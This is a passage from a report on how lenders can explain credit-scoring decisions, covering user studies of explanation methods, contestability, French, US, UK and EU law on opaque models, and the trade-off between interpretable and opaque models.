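| Work out the result after one input changes | 77% | 62% | 54% |
| Both | 64% | 46% | 36% |

Guessing would get each task right 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time. Participants did clearly best with the trees, though their accuracy fell as the trees required more steps. For the changed input, their answers about the network were not statistically better than guessing. On the first task, the gap between the logistic regression and the network was too small to be evidence of a difference.

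The comparison favours neural networks, because a lender's real network would not fit on a worksheet. Even with this tiny one, some participants took more than half an hour. But the results also show a risk for lenders with logistic models. More than a third of participants got the result wrong even with a worksheet, which supports the Court's view that a formula alone is not an adequate explanation. The notice above avoids this problem by doing the arithmetic for the applicant.

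People who can follow a model may still fail to notice when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw a model with two inputs and others a model with eight. Half of each group saw the coefficients, and the rest saw only the predicted price. Every version of the model predicted the same price for each of the ten ordinary apartments in the main test, so only the presentation differed.

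In the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were worst, so disclosing more of a model can make it harder to understand. The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see that coefficient corrected the price less than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result.

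The likely cause was too much information. In the last experiment, the researchers added text saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

These participants used a model as an adviser, so they resemble a loan officer reviewing a refusal more than the applicant who received it. A lender that offers human review could therefore ask the officer to assess the file before seeing the score, and could flag anything unusual in the record. Listing the recorded facts before the reasons might help the applicant, though the experiments did not test this.

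### What readers infer that is not there

A more recent study, *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), comes closer to a refused applicant's position. The researchers trained a neural network with six inputs on credit records and presented its output as a score for people who wanted a higher credit card limit. They first interviewed nine people who had no training in machine learning but had applied for a credit card. The interviewees answered questions much like the second and third in the test above, using one type of explanation at a time.

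Participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained. When it did not contain the answer, they usually failed to notice and made one up. Given SHAP values, four of the nine thought a negative contribution showed which way to change the input. Given a counterfactual, seven thought the facts it changed were the ones that had mattered most to the decision. Showing all the explanations side by side did not reliably correct these mistakes, because people tended to stick with the one they liked and use the others to confirm it.

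The researchers then tested 316 people online. Each saw either SHAP values or curves showing how an applicant's score would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. Six of the ten questions could not be answered from the explanation, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". Some participants could question a chatbot before the test but not during it.

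| Help before the test | "Cannot tell" questions correct, SHAP values | "Cannot tell" questions correct, curves |
|---|---|---|
| A short written note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| A chatbot that explained what the display could not show | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| A chatbot that did this and also supplied the missing explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

With only the note, people who saw SHAP values answered 67.6% of the questions that could be answered from those values. The full chatbot greatly improved test scores but did not significantly change how easy people said the explanations were to understand. This is another reason to test readers on the content.

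The participants judged sample applicants, so the study does not show how people behave after a lender refuses them. Its scoring is also strict. A participant who concluded that more on-time payments would raise an applicant's score lost the mark if the explanation did not establish this, even if it was true of the network.

The type of model determines how much harm such guesses do. If a linear scorecard shows that our applicant's income gave them fewer points than average, a reader will naturally infer that a higher income would raise the score. That is true for every applicant, because each input has one fixed coefficient. In a neural network, the effect of more income can change direction or differ between applicants. A scorecard is therefore less likely to mislead a careless reader, an advantage that tests of faithfulness do not measure.

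Applicants can still misread explanations from these simpler models. In the logistic model, an income of €4,600 would have reversed the refusal, but income ranked only third among the reasons, so applicants still cannot infer a factor's importance from a counterfactual. In the shallow tree, the reason for the refusal was an income under €2,500, but raising it to €2,500 would not have reversed the decision. Lenders should correct such likely misreadings in the notice, as the tree notice did with its sentence about a higher income.

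Research that matches explanation methods to legal duties often doesn't consider whether people understand the explanations. When Sovrano and colleagues scored such methods against the AI Act, they treated presenting the result to users as a separate task, so SHAP could rank first even if readers got a third of the basic questions about it wrong. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts also found the explanations they saw hard to understand, and one remarked, "but I am a lawyer". Górski cites a study in which tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with.

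*An Uninterpretable Right* argues that rights to an explanation are misleading because legal and machine reasoning are too different. This argument is too broad to cover the simplest disputes. An applicant who can prove that a missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name does not need to reconcile the two kinds of reasoning to contest the decision.

### What it takes to overturn a decision

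People can use an explanation to do better next time, which researchers call recourse, or to argue that the lender got this decision wrong, which they call contestability. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the usual post-hoc methods help little with contestability.

They judge a decision by the lender's own standard. Our lender refuses anyone with a default risk of 20% or more. If only 15% of people with the applicant's true facts default, the refusal is wrong by that standard, whatever the model estimated. So the applicant needs evidence of the real risk, but a post-hoc explanation describes only the model.

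Selbst and Barocas suggested that people could find errors by comparing an explanation with their own sense of how lending should work. Suppose a neural network refuses our applicant at 70% of the credit limit but would approve the same person at 69%. The applicant may reasonably feel that two such similar cases should get the same decision. If that intuition is right, one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the approval. The conflict then shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near this case, and most models do. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and anchors.

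A readable formula gives the applicant somewhat more basis for contesting a decision. Suppose that, with other facts held the same, true default risk never rises with income, but a lender's logistic model has a coefficient that makes its estimate rise. The estimate and the true risk can then match at one income at most, so the model is wrong about almost everybody. But this does not show that refusing the applicant was wrong. If the estimate is 47.5% and the true risk is 30%, the lender would refuse the loan either way.

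Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

If both recorded missed payments are errors, the logistic model gives the applicant a risk of 15.4%, and a lender that trusts its model has to approve the loan. Freiesleben and colleagues want applicants to be able to try a limited number of alternative inputs. An applicant with the points table can do this at home. A lender that uses a neural network would have to provide a tool or run the inputs itself.

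But the applicant also needs proof that the data are wrong. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) calls the lack of such proof "explanation without evidence": someone told that a lender refused them for "insufficient credit history" cannot verify the reason. The notice to our applicant should therefore give the dates of the missed payments and the accounts concerned.

Suppose the lender trains 100 models, changing only arbitrary settings such as the random seed, and they perform about equally well. If 70 refuse our applicant and 30 approve, then at least 30% of the models are wrong about this person, whichever decision is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues use this share as a lower bound on the chance of error.

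The bound is the chance that a model picked at random gets this applicant wrong. It does not mean that a particular refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong. If refusal is the right answer, the lender's model got it right. Disagreement among the models is a good reason to have someone review the file, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision without further evidence. Interpretable models have the same problem. McTavish and colleagues counted more than 2,000 different small trees with nearly equal scores, and an applicant who sees only one of them cannot know what the others would have decided.

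**Evidence missing from the model.** Our applicant may have missed the payments during a hospital stay, or have savings at another bank. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that an ideal model with more information makes no more mistakes on average than one with less. The lender's real model has no input for hospital stays, so a person has to weigh this evidence. An applicant who sees a complete list of the four facts the lender used can tell that it did not consider savings. A US notice that gives four principal reasons from a model with 20 inputs does not show whether the lender considered savings.

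They argue that people may already have a right to all this under the GDPR. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which fits the third kind of evidence well. Trying alternative inputs resembles the Court's suggestion that a company explain how different data would have changed the result. The case for disclosing disagreement between models is weaker. The Court required an account of the procedure the company actually applied, and the lender never used the other 99 models, which would also cost money to train.

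Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, count a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so trigger a review, even if that information would not get the decision reversed. A single counterfactual can be enough. A rejected job applicant who is told "You would have been offered an interview if you had been white" has strong grounds to demand a review.

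A company has little reason to volunteer that sentence, and counterfactuals meant to help people improve will not include it, because nobody can change their race. Changing one characteristic at a time can also miss discrimination that affects only people with a combination of characteristics, such as women from one ethnic group. Testing every combination takes three changes for two yes-or-no characteristics and 31 for five. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model.

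With the four-input scorecard, our applicant can see without asking that ethnicity is not an input. They still cannot rule out that another input, most obviously length of residence, acts as a proxy for it.

### The points for years at the address

The first scorecard in this report adds 5 points for each year at the current address. Our applicant, with one year at their address, scored 10 and needed 30. Someone with the same income, missed payments and credit use but five years at their address would have scored 30 and received the loan. The four extra years add 20 points, more than the 15 deducted for a missed payment. Anyone can understand this rule, but the scorecard does not show that it is a good one.

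Selbst and Barocas point out that once people understand a rule, they usually judge it by intuition. Here they can easily suppose that people who stay in one place lead steadier lives and repay their debts, or just as easily that people move because they have found better jobs. People can also intuitively reject a rule that predicts well. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, mention a finding that dog owners tend to be less creditworthy, which few dog owners who were refused credit would accept as a reason. Machine learning is valuable partly because it finds patterns that nobody expected, so Selbst and Barocas want companies to explain how they developed a model as well as what it does.

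For years at the address, the lender's development records should answer several questions:

- Among past borrowers with similar incomes, missed payments and credit use, did those who had moved recently default more often?
- How much worse were the predictions without this input?
- Did each extra year make the same difference, or did the effect stop after two or three?
- How did the rule affect people who are more likely to have moved recently, such as young adults and new immigrants?

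Our applicant cannot answer any of these questions from the coefficient of 5, and has no loan records to check. Huang and Grote treat such questions as part of justifying the model as a whole, and they place the burden of answering them on those who build and use it. Good answers would support the rule in general, but the applicant could still argue that it misjudges them, for example because they moved to be nearer a permanent job.

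Reinhart (2019), in *Interpretable and explainable models*, gives the usual reply in favour of readable models, that people can challenge a clear rule when it is obviously wrong or biased. The points for residence are not obviously wrong, so seeing them will rarely be enough to overturn a refusal. But our applicant can show that these points made the difference between refusal and approval, and can ask the lender for the evidence behind them. That should meet Huang and Grote's standard for a review.

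A lender with a neural network could rerun the model with our applicant's time at the address changed to five years. If the network then approved the loan, the applicant could ask the same question about residence. But the result would apply only to that applicant, since four more years might make no difference to the next applicant's score or might even lower it. The scorecard gives everyone 5 points a year, so a consumer organisation that obtained one applicant's points table could challenge the rule on behalf of everyone the lender had refused under it.

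## Whether an opaque model may lawfully be used, and what replacing it costs

A lender could avoid many of these difficulties by replacing its neural network with a scorecard, but it may hesitate if the scorecard predicts defaults less accurately. Legislators, courts and regulators can also limit the choice by barring a kind of model, demanding the same explanation whatever the model, or asking organisations to justify choosing an opaque one.

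### France bars algorithms that rewrite their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament passed a law that let public authorities base more individual decisions on an algorithm alone. Opponents asked the Constitutional Council to strike it down, arguing that a self-learning algorithm could rewrite the rules it applies, so the authority would not know which rules had produced a decision. In decision 2018-765 DC the Council upheld the provision but set strict conditions on its use.

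The duties to disclose an algorithm and explain it on request became conditions for letting it decide alone. The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The person affected must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a legally protected secret, it may not base a decision on that algorithm alone.

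The Council also required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

That conclusion concerns how a model changes, so it can rule out even a simple model. If a public loan fund uses a logistic model that adjusts its coefficients every night to the latest repayments, and nobody checks the new values, the fund may not let the model decide alone, even though anyone can read its formula. A neural network that the fund trains once, tests, approves and then leaves unchanged does not revise its own rules. But the fund would still have to explain each case in detail and intelligibly, and it would probably fail to do so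 with a large network. French law may therefore keep many opaque models out of fully automated public decisions, although the Council's reasoning does not mention neural networks. The ruling does not cover private lenders or officials who use an algorithm only as an aid.

### US credit law accepts no excuse for complexity

US credit law does not bar any kind of model. However, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that prevents it from accurately and specifically stating its real reasons for refusing credit. Lenders must give these reasons even when an algorithm is too complex for them to identify them, and not understanding their own model is no defence.

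Under a footnote to the circular, lenders could use post-hoc explanations, but because such explanations only approximate the model, lenders had to be able to check their accuracy. The CFPB warned that this might be impossible with less interpretable models.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses the wording of notices. The regulator publishes a sample form listing common reasons for refusal, but a lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the rule, even if the lender believes profession matters because it predicts income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shop they use, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. Models that use hundreds of unusual inputs make such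 mistakes more likely, because few of those inputs appear on a standard form.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The bureau said in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It said much of its guidance had gone beyond the statutes, but it did not single out either circular, and it called the withdrawals "not necessarily final".

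The legal duty survived the withdrawal of the 2023 circular because, as the circular itself stated, such circulars impose no legal requirements. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires specific reasons, and the commentary on Regulation B requires them to describe the factors the lender actually scored. Orrick InfoBytes' *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports three principal changes in the amendments that took effect on 21 July 2026. The amendments removed provisions on disparate impact (neutral practices that harm a protected group more than others), narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants, and restricted certain special-purpose lending programmes. None of these changes affects the statement of reasons.

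Lenders face less pressure from the CFPB, which said it would not prioritise action against companies that depart from the withdrawn guidance. But state attorneys general and banking regulators also enforce federal consumer finance law, and applicants can sue under the act. A court could reach the 2022 circular's conclusion without citing it. The duty has no exception for complex models, so a lender that cannot determine the true reasons for its model's decisions breaks the law whenever it refuses an applicant who is owed them.

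### The UK regulator asks for a justification

The ICO tells organisations to choose the most interpretable technique that suits the task and to record how they came to select a black box. It says they should prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes for data about people's behaviour or social characteristics, where discrimination is a particular danger. It accepts that more complex systems may be appropriate for biological or physical data, such as protein structures, and that the most effective methods for images, speech and video are likely to be opaque.

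Missed payments and credit use describe behaviour, so our lender belongs in the stricter group. The ICO also says that standards in financial services "largely dictate" fully transparent systems for loan decisions. The guidance still allows an organisation to use a black box if it has considered the risks in advance, has the capacity to run the system responsibly, and has additional tools that can give people meaningful information about the reasons for a result.

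The guidance is not law, and it predates the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so a UK lender should also check the current statute. In practice, the guidance affects the evidence a lender needs, and a lender that never tried an interpretable model will have little to put in the record.

### EU law does not prescribe a type of model

The GDPR regulates automated decisions and what people may learn about them, but it does not specify the software. Rudin reads it as requiring only an explanation, not an interpretable model. The AI Act comes closer to regulating design, because Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. For systems such as credit scoring, however, this requirement was postponed to 2 December 2027, and it helps loan officers understand the output more than it helps applicants.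 A provider of an opaque model could try to comply by supplying clear instructions and a tested explanation tool.

Douglas argues that the right to an explanation is feasible only with interpretable models. This argument is therefore an inference from a legal duty and a claim about what post-hoc methods can deliver, and it is only as strong as that claim.

### When a missing explanation makes a model unlawful

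Whether a lender may lawfully use a model that nobody can explain faithfully depends a good deal on what the law requires the lender to explain. If the law requires only the main reasons for a decision, a lender may be able to find and check them without describing the whole calculation. The 2022 circular allowed for this by letting lenders use approximations whose accuracy they could validate.

Whether a lender may use an opaque model also depends on whether explanation is a condition of using it. The French Council made it one, but in the Austrian energy supplier case, the data protection authority found the automated refusal lawful and separately ordered the company to explain it. A lender in that company's position can keep its decision but must explain it. If its model makes explanation impossible, it risks a fine after every refusal and may have little practical choice but to replace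 the model.

Finally, a lender may be unable to explain only some of a model's decisions. Suppose a lender checks its reasons against its neural network and can confirm them for 970 of 1,000 refusals. It could have a loan officer decide the remaining 30 without seeing the score. Under the CFPB's commentary, the reasons for those decisions would then have to come from the facts the officer actually reviewed. The lender would have to set the network aside only for those 30 cases, but it can do this only if it checks every refusal before sending the notice.

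### The case for leaving the black box closed

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made the best-known argument for keeping opaque models in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). In their view, an explanation should help a person understand a decision, contest it and see what would bring a better result in future. A counterfactual can do this without describing the model's internal logic. In one of their examples, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The applicant doesn't have to understand the model, and the company reveals little of what it regards as a trade secret.

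The Court of Justice later gave this view some support by suggesting that telling people how different data would have changed the result could be enough to explain a credit profile. US law supports it less, because a lender must name its principal reasons and the easiest way to reverse a refusal may involve a minor one. In the logistic model, a higher income would have reversed our applicant's refusal, although income ranked only third among the reasons. A notice that mentioned only income would have left out the missed payments.

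Rudin argues that counterfactuals are not sufficient for high-stakes decisions. The smallest change may differ from person to person, so $1,000 less debt may be the natural suggestion for one applicant and the wrong one for another. Counterfactuals also help little when someone has to combine the model's result with information that the model lacks. Suppose our applicant has savings at another bank. With the first scorecard, a loan officer can see that the applicant is 20 points short, that a missed payment took off 15 points and that €1,000 of monthly income added 10. The officer can then judge whether the savings should make up the difference. The counterfactual "With credit use at 30% you would have been approved" doesn't give the officer any point values to weigh the savings against.

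This objection is strongest where a person makes the final decision. It is weaker where the applicant only wants to know whether a wrongly recorded missed payment affected the decision, since this can be answered by testing one counterfactual.

### Rudin's proposed rule

Rudin suggests a "possible mandate" against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Organisations would be responsible for using a black box only where no such interpretable model exists. Rudin adds that selling a black box when one does exist could count as false advertising. Because companies earn money from secret models, she proposes paying developers a lump sum for interpretable models that they then publish. She accepts that a mandate applied too broadly could discourage companies from useful work.

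The hard part is proving that no equally accurate scorecard exists, since a lender may have failed to find one that does. Finding the best small tree or scorecard can be computationally very difficult, as Rudin says, and a lender that prefers its neural network has little incentive to search well. The rule would need to specify which methods the lender must try and how much effort it must make. It would also need to define "equally well", because two models almost never produce identical test results.

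Rudin's weaker proposal avoids much of this. An organisation that introduces a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. It would at least have to try those methods, and regulators and competitors could question the figures. None of the laws discussed here contains either rule. The ICO's advice that organisations record how they selected a black box comes closest to the weaker rule.

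### Why many different models predict equally well

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She limits this claim mainly to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a lender's records. She argues that simple methods often perform about as well as complex ones on such data when it is carefully prepared.

Past records rarely show that one model is best. Suppose one rule refuses anyone with two or more missed payments and another refuses anyone who uses more than 60% of their credit limit. People who miss payments also tend to use much of their limit, so on 1,000 past loans the two rules agree on 940 borrowers. Of the other 60, the first rule is correct for 31 and the second for 29. Their accuracy differs by 0.2 percentage points, far too little to show which will be more accurate next year.

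The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The thousands of near-best small trees that McTavish and colleagues counted are an example. When very many models score close to the best, there is a good chance that at least one is short enough to read, but this is not guaranteed, because the records may contain a pattern that only a complicated formula can express.

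Chance also limits how much a more complex model can improve predictions. If 15% of borrowers with the same recorded facts default, no model that uses only those facts can tell which ones will. A more complex model helps only if the facts combine in a way that the simple model misses, and if enough past loans show the pattern. The opaque model in the earlier example used such a combination, since it penalised missed payments only when credit use was also high. A plain linear model cannot reproduce its scores, but a tree with two tests reproduces them exactly.

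The two rules above are equally accurate, but they give different decisions for 60 people in every 1,000. Choosing the more readable rule may cost the lender nothing, but some applicants will be refused loans they would have received under the other rule.

### What the comparisons found

Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team improved performance more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data, and its most accurate models ended up using a few meaningful inputs. Experiments that train every method once on the same fixed table don't measure this advantage of models that people can read.

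Rudin's best-known comparison concerns COMPAS, which can use more than 130 facts about a defendant. A rule list found by an algorithm called CORELS predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. On records from Broward County in Florida, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a lender would lose by replacing a modern ensemble, because experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning. Rudin also reports that interpretable and standard machine learning methods predict reoffending about equally well, which is more relevant to the lender.

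Short models are less exposed to typing errors because they need fewer entries, an advantage that accuracy tests on clean data don't measure. If each entry has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one, compared with 4% for a form with four entries.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven other common methods on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all of them, in 68,500 training runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Additive models are more flexible than scorecards, so the result does not show that a plain linear model or a three-level tree would do as well.

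Opaque methods are also improving. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables. On classification tasks with up to 10,000 records, TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours. A lender that compared opaque and interpretable models a few years ago may therefore underestimate how much accuracy it now gives up by using an interpretable one. Every benchmark averages over many datasets, so the lender can measure the difference for its own lending only by testing both kinds of model on its own loans.

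### Additive models are accurate but take longer to state

An additive model replaces each coefficient in a linear model with a curve and adds up one value from each input's curve. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

Suppose a lender's additive model uses this invented curve for credit use, in log-odds of default:

| Share of the limit in use | Amount added |
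|---|---|
| Up to 30% | 0.0 |
| 31% to 50% | 0.2 |
| 51% to 70% | 0.9 |
| Above 70% | 1.0 |

Our applicant, at 70% credit use, gets 0.9. If the average applicant gets 0.3, the lender can say that credit use contributes exactly 0.6. The table shows that reducing credit use to 50% would subtract 0.7, while a further reduction to 30% would subtract only another 0.2. The earlier logistic model, with its coefficient of 2.0, would have subtracted 0.4 for each reduction. If the sharp rise above 50% is real, the additive model predicts better and gives the applicant better information.

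With an additive model, however, the lender can no longer summarise the effect of credit use in one number. Describing a model with 15 inputs in full takes 15 curves, and giving an applicant only those curves would probably fail the Court of Justice's test for the same reason as giving them only a formula. A notice to one applicant is much shorter, because it needs only the values that apply to them and the values they could reach. The ICO lists additive models as broadly interpretable, along with linear models and trees.

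Two features can make an additive model's decisions harder to explain or defend. First, training may produce a jagged curve, on which predicted risk falls as an input rises from 62% to 64% simply because a few past borrowers in that range happened to repay. The lender can describe such a dip but could hardly defend it. Second, many additive models include terms for pairs of inputs, which often improve accuracy. The lender should report each such term as one joint reason, as with products of inputs in a linear model, but a model with dozens of these terms is no longer easy to follow.

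Rudin recommends scoring systems for lenders that want a shorter model. These are linear models with few inputs and small whole-number points. One of her examples predicts rearrest from five yes-or-no facts, each of which adds or subtracts one point. She warns that rounding the coefficients of a logistic model tends to produce inaccurate scores. Searching directly for the best whole numbers works better but takes far more computing.

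### What monotonic constraints add

A monotonic constraint allows a model's score to move in only one direction as one input rises while the others stay the same. A lender could require, for example, that estimated risk never falls as missed payments increase. The constraint fixes the sign of a coefficient in a linear model and keeps an input's curve from reversing direction in an additive model. Developers can also apply such constraints to tree ensembles and some neural networks, which remain opaque but become easier to explain.

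A monotonic constraint helps counterfactual explanations most. If predicted risk can never rise as credit use falls, a model that would approve an applicant at 50% of the credit limit would also approve them at any lower figure, so the lender can truthfully write "at 50% or less". Without the constraint, the lender has to test values near each counterfactual.

Monotonicity also makes sufficient reasons easy to check. Suppose the network's risk estimate is monotonic in all four inputs, and the lender wants to know whether missed payments and credit use alone guarantee the refusal. The lender keeps those two inputs at the applicant's actual values, sets income and years at the address to the most favourable values the system accepts, and runs the network once. If the network still refuses, no accepted income or length of residence could have changed the result. For an unconstrained network,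 an exact answer can require an enormous number of runs.

The constraints do not show how the facts combine, and the ranking of the reasons still depends on the baseline. A wrong constraint also makes the model less accurate. If people who have just moved for a better job repay unusually well, forcing predicted risk to fall with every year at the address would prevent the model from learning that pattern.

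### Explaining one model while deciding with another

If a lender uses an ensemble to decide applications accurately and a scorecard to explain its refusals clearly, the explanations may be missing or wrong. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 people based on the ensemble, but would have approved 60 of them based on the scorecard. The scorecard can't supply a reason for refusing those 60. The other 940 would have been refused under either model, but perhaps for different reasons.

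The CFPB's commentary requires lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement to take their reasons for a refusal from the part that the applicant failed. If the score leads to the refusal, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and an officer then refuses, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is inconclusive and the officer refuses, they must come from both. If a fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

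The same logic should apply to two models in sequence. Suppose a lender uses a neural network to approve some of the applicants its scorecard refused. Although the network can only help these applicants, those it does not approve have failed both models, so the lender may still have to explain the network's result.

Explaining the wrong model can also lead to false accusations. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and found that race had an effect in that model. It then accused COMPAS of depending on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A lender's substitute model could instead make a discriminatory system look harmless.

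Some banks and insurers use an opaque model to build an interpretable one, which then makes the decisions. An explanation drawn from the interpretable model is true because that model made the decision. A lender can also compare the two models to see how much accuracy it gives up by using the interpretable one. If staff see the opaque model's results while they handle applications, the ICO expects the organisation to document and explain that model to the same standard as the deciding model.

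### A procedure for choosing

The lender should fit interpretable models first, trying at least a scorecard, a shallow tree and an additive model with monotonic constraints, and tuning them as carefully as it would an ensemble. Reading these early models may reveal errors in the data. Rudin describes controlling a model's size by minimising its error rate plus a penalty for each additional rule or endpoint. With a penalty of 0.01, every extra endpoint must reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point. Suppose a tree with five endpoints is wrong 20% of the time and one with 40 endpoints is wrong 18.5% of the time. The larger tree would need to reduce the error rate by 35 points to justify its size, but it reduces it by only 1.5, so the lender would choose the smaller one. With a penalty of 0.0004, the required reduction is only 1.4 points, so the lender would choose the larger one.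 Writing down the penalty lets others question how strongly the lender favours simplicity.

Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare models when defaults are rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a lender that approves everyone is 95% accurate. It is better to fix the number of approvals, then compare defaults and profit. In the invented example below, each model approves 7,000 of 10,000 applicants, a repaid loan earns €300 and a default loses €2,500.

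| Model | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | 350 | €1,120,000 |
| Additive model | 334 | €1,164,800 |
| Tree ensemble | 329 | €1,178,800 |

Replacing the ensemble with the scorecard costs €58,800 a year, about 5% of the profit, while replacing it with the additive model costs €14,000. Hiring one more employee to check post-hoc explanations could cost more than either replacement.

The lender should also look at the applicants on whom the two models disagree. Suppose the scorecard and the ensemble agree on 6,700 approvals, and each approves 300 people whom the other refuses. In the scorecard's group of 300, 45 people default, compared with 24 in the ensemble's. With groups this small, the true cost of using the scorecard could plausibly be anywhere from about €16,000 to €101,000. The lender also knows only whether the people it lent to repaid. If the old system refused most of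 the people whom the ensemble would now approve, their default rate is a guess. Lending to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off would provide real evidence.

To test whether it can meet the duty, the lender should draw 200 refusals at random, write the explanation that the law requires for each, and check every statement against the model that made the decision. For a US notice, it should check whether the leading reasons are the same under both baselines in the commentary. For an explanation under the GDPR, it should check whether a short account can accurately describe what the system did. Even if all 200 pass, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%, or 45 of this lender's 3,000 refusals a year. The lender therefore needs a fallback, such as a decision by an officer who does not see the score, and should set in advance the failure rate above which it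 will drop the model.

The lender should record its choice, the models it tried and how it tuned them, the gap with its margin of uncertainty, the results of the explanation test, and who approved the decision. In this example, the additive model is the better choice on these figures unless the lender can show that checking the ensemble's explanations would cost less than €14,000 a year. The lender should repeat the comparison whenever it retrains, because both the gap and the available methods will have changed.
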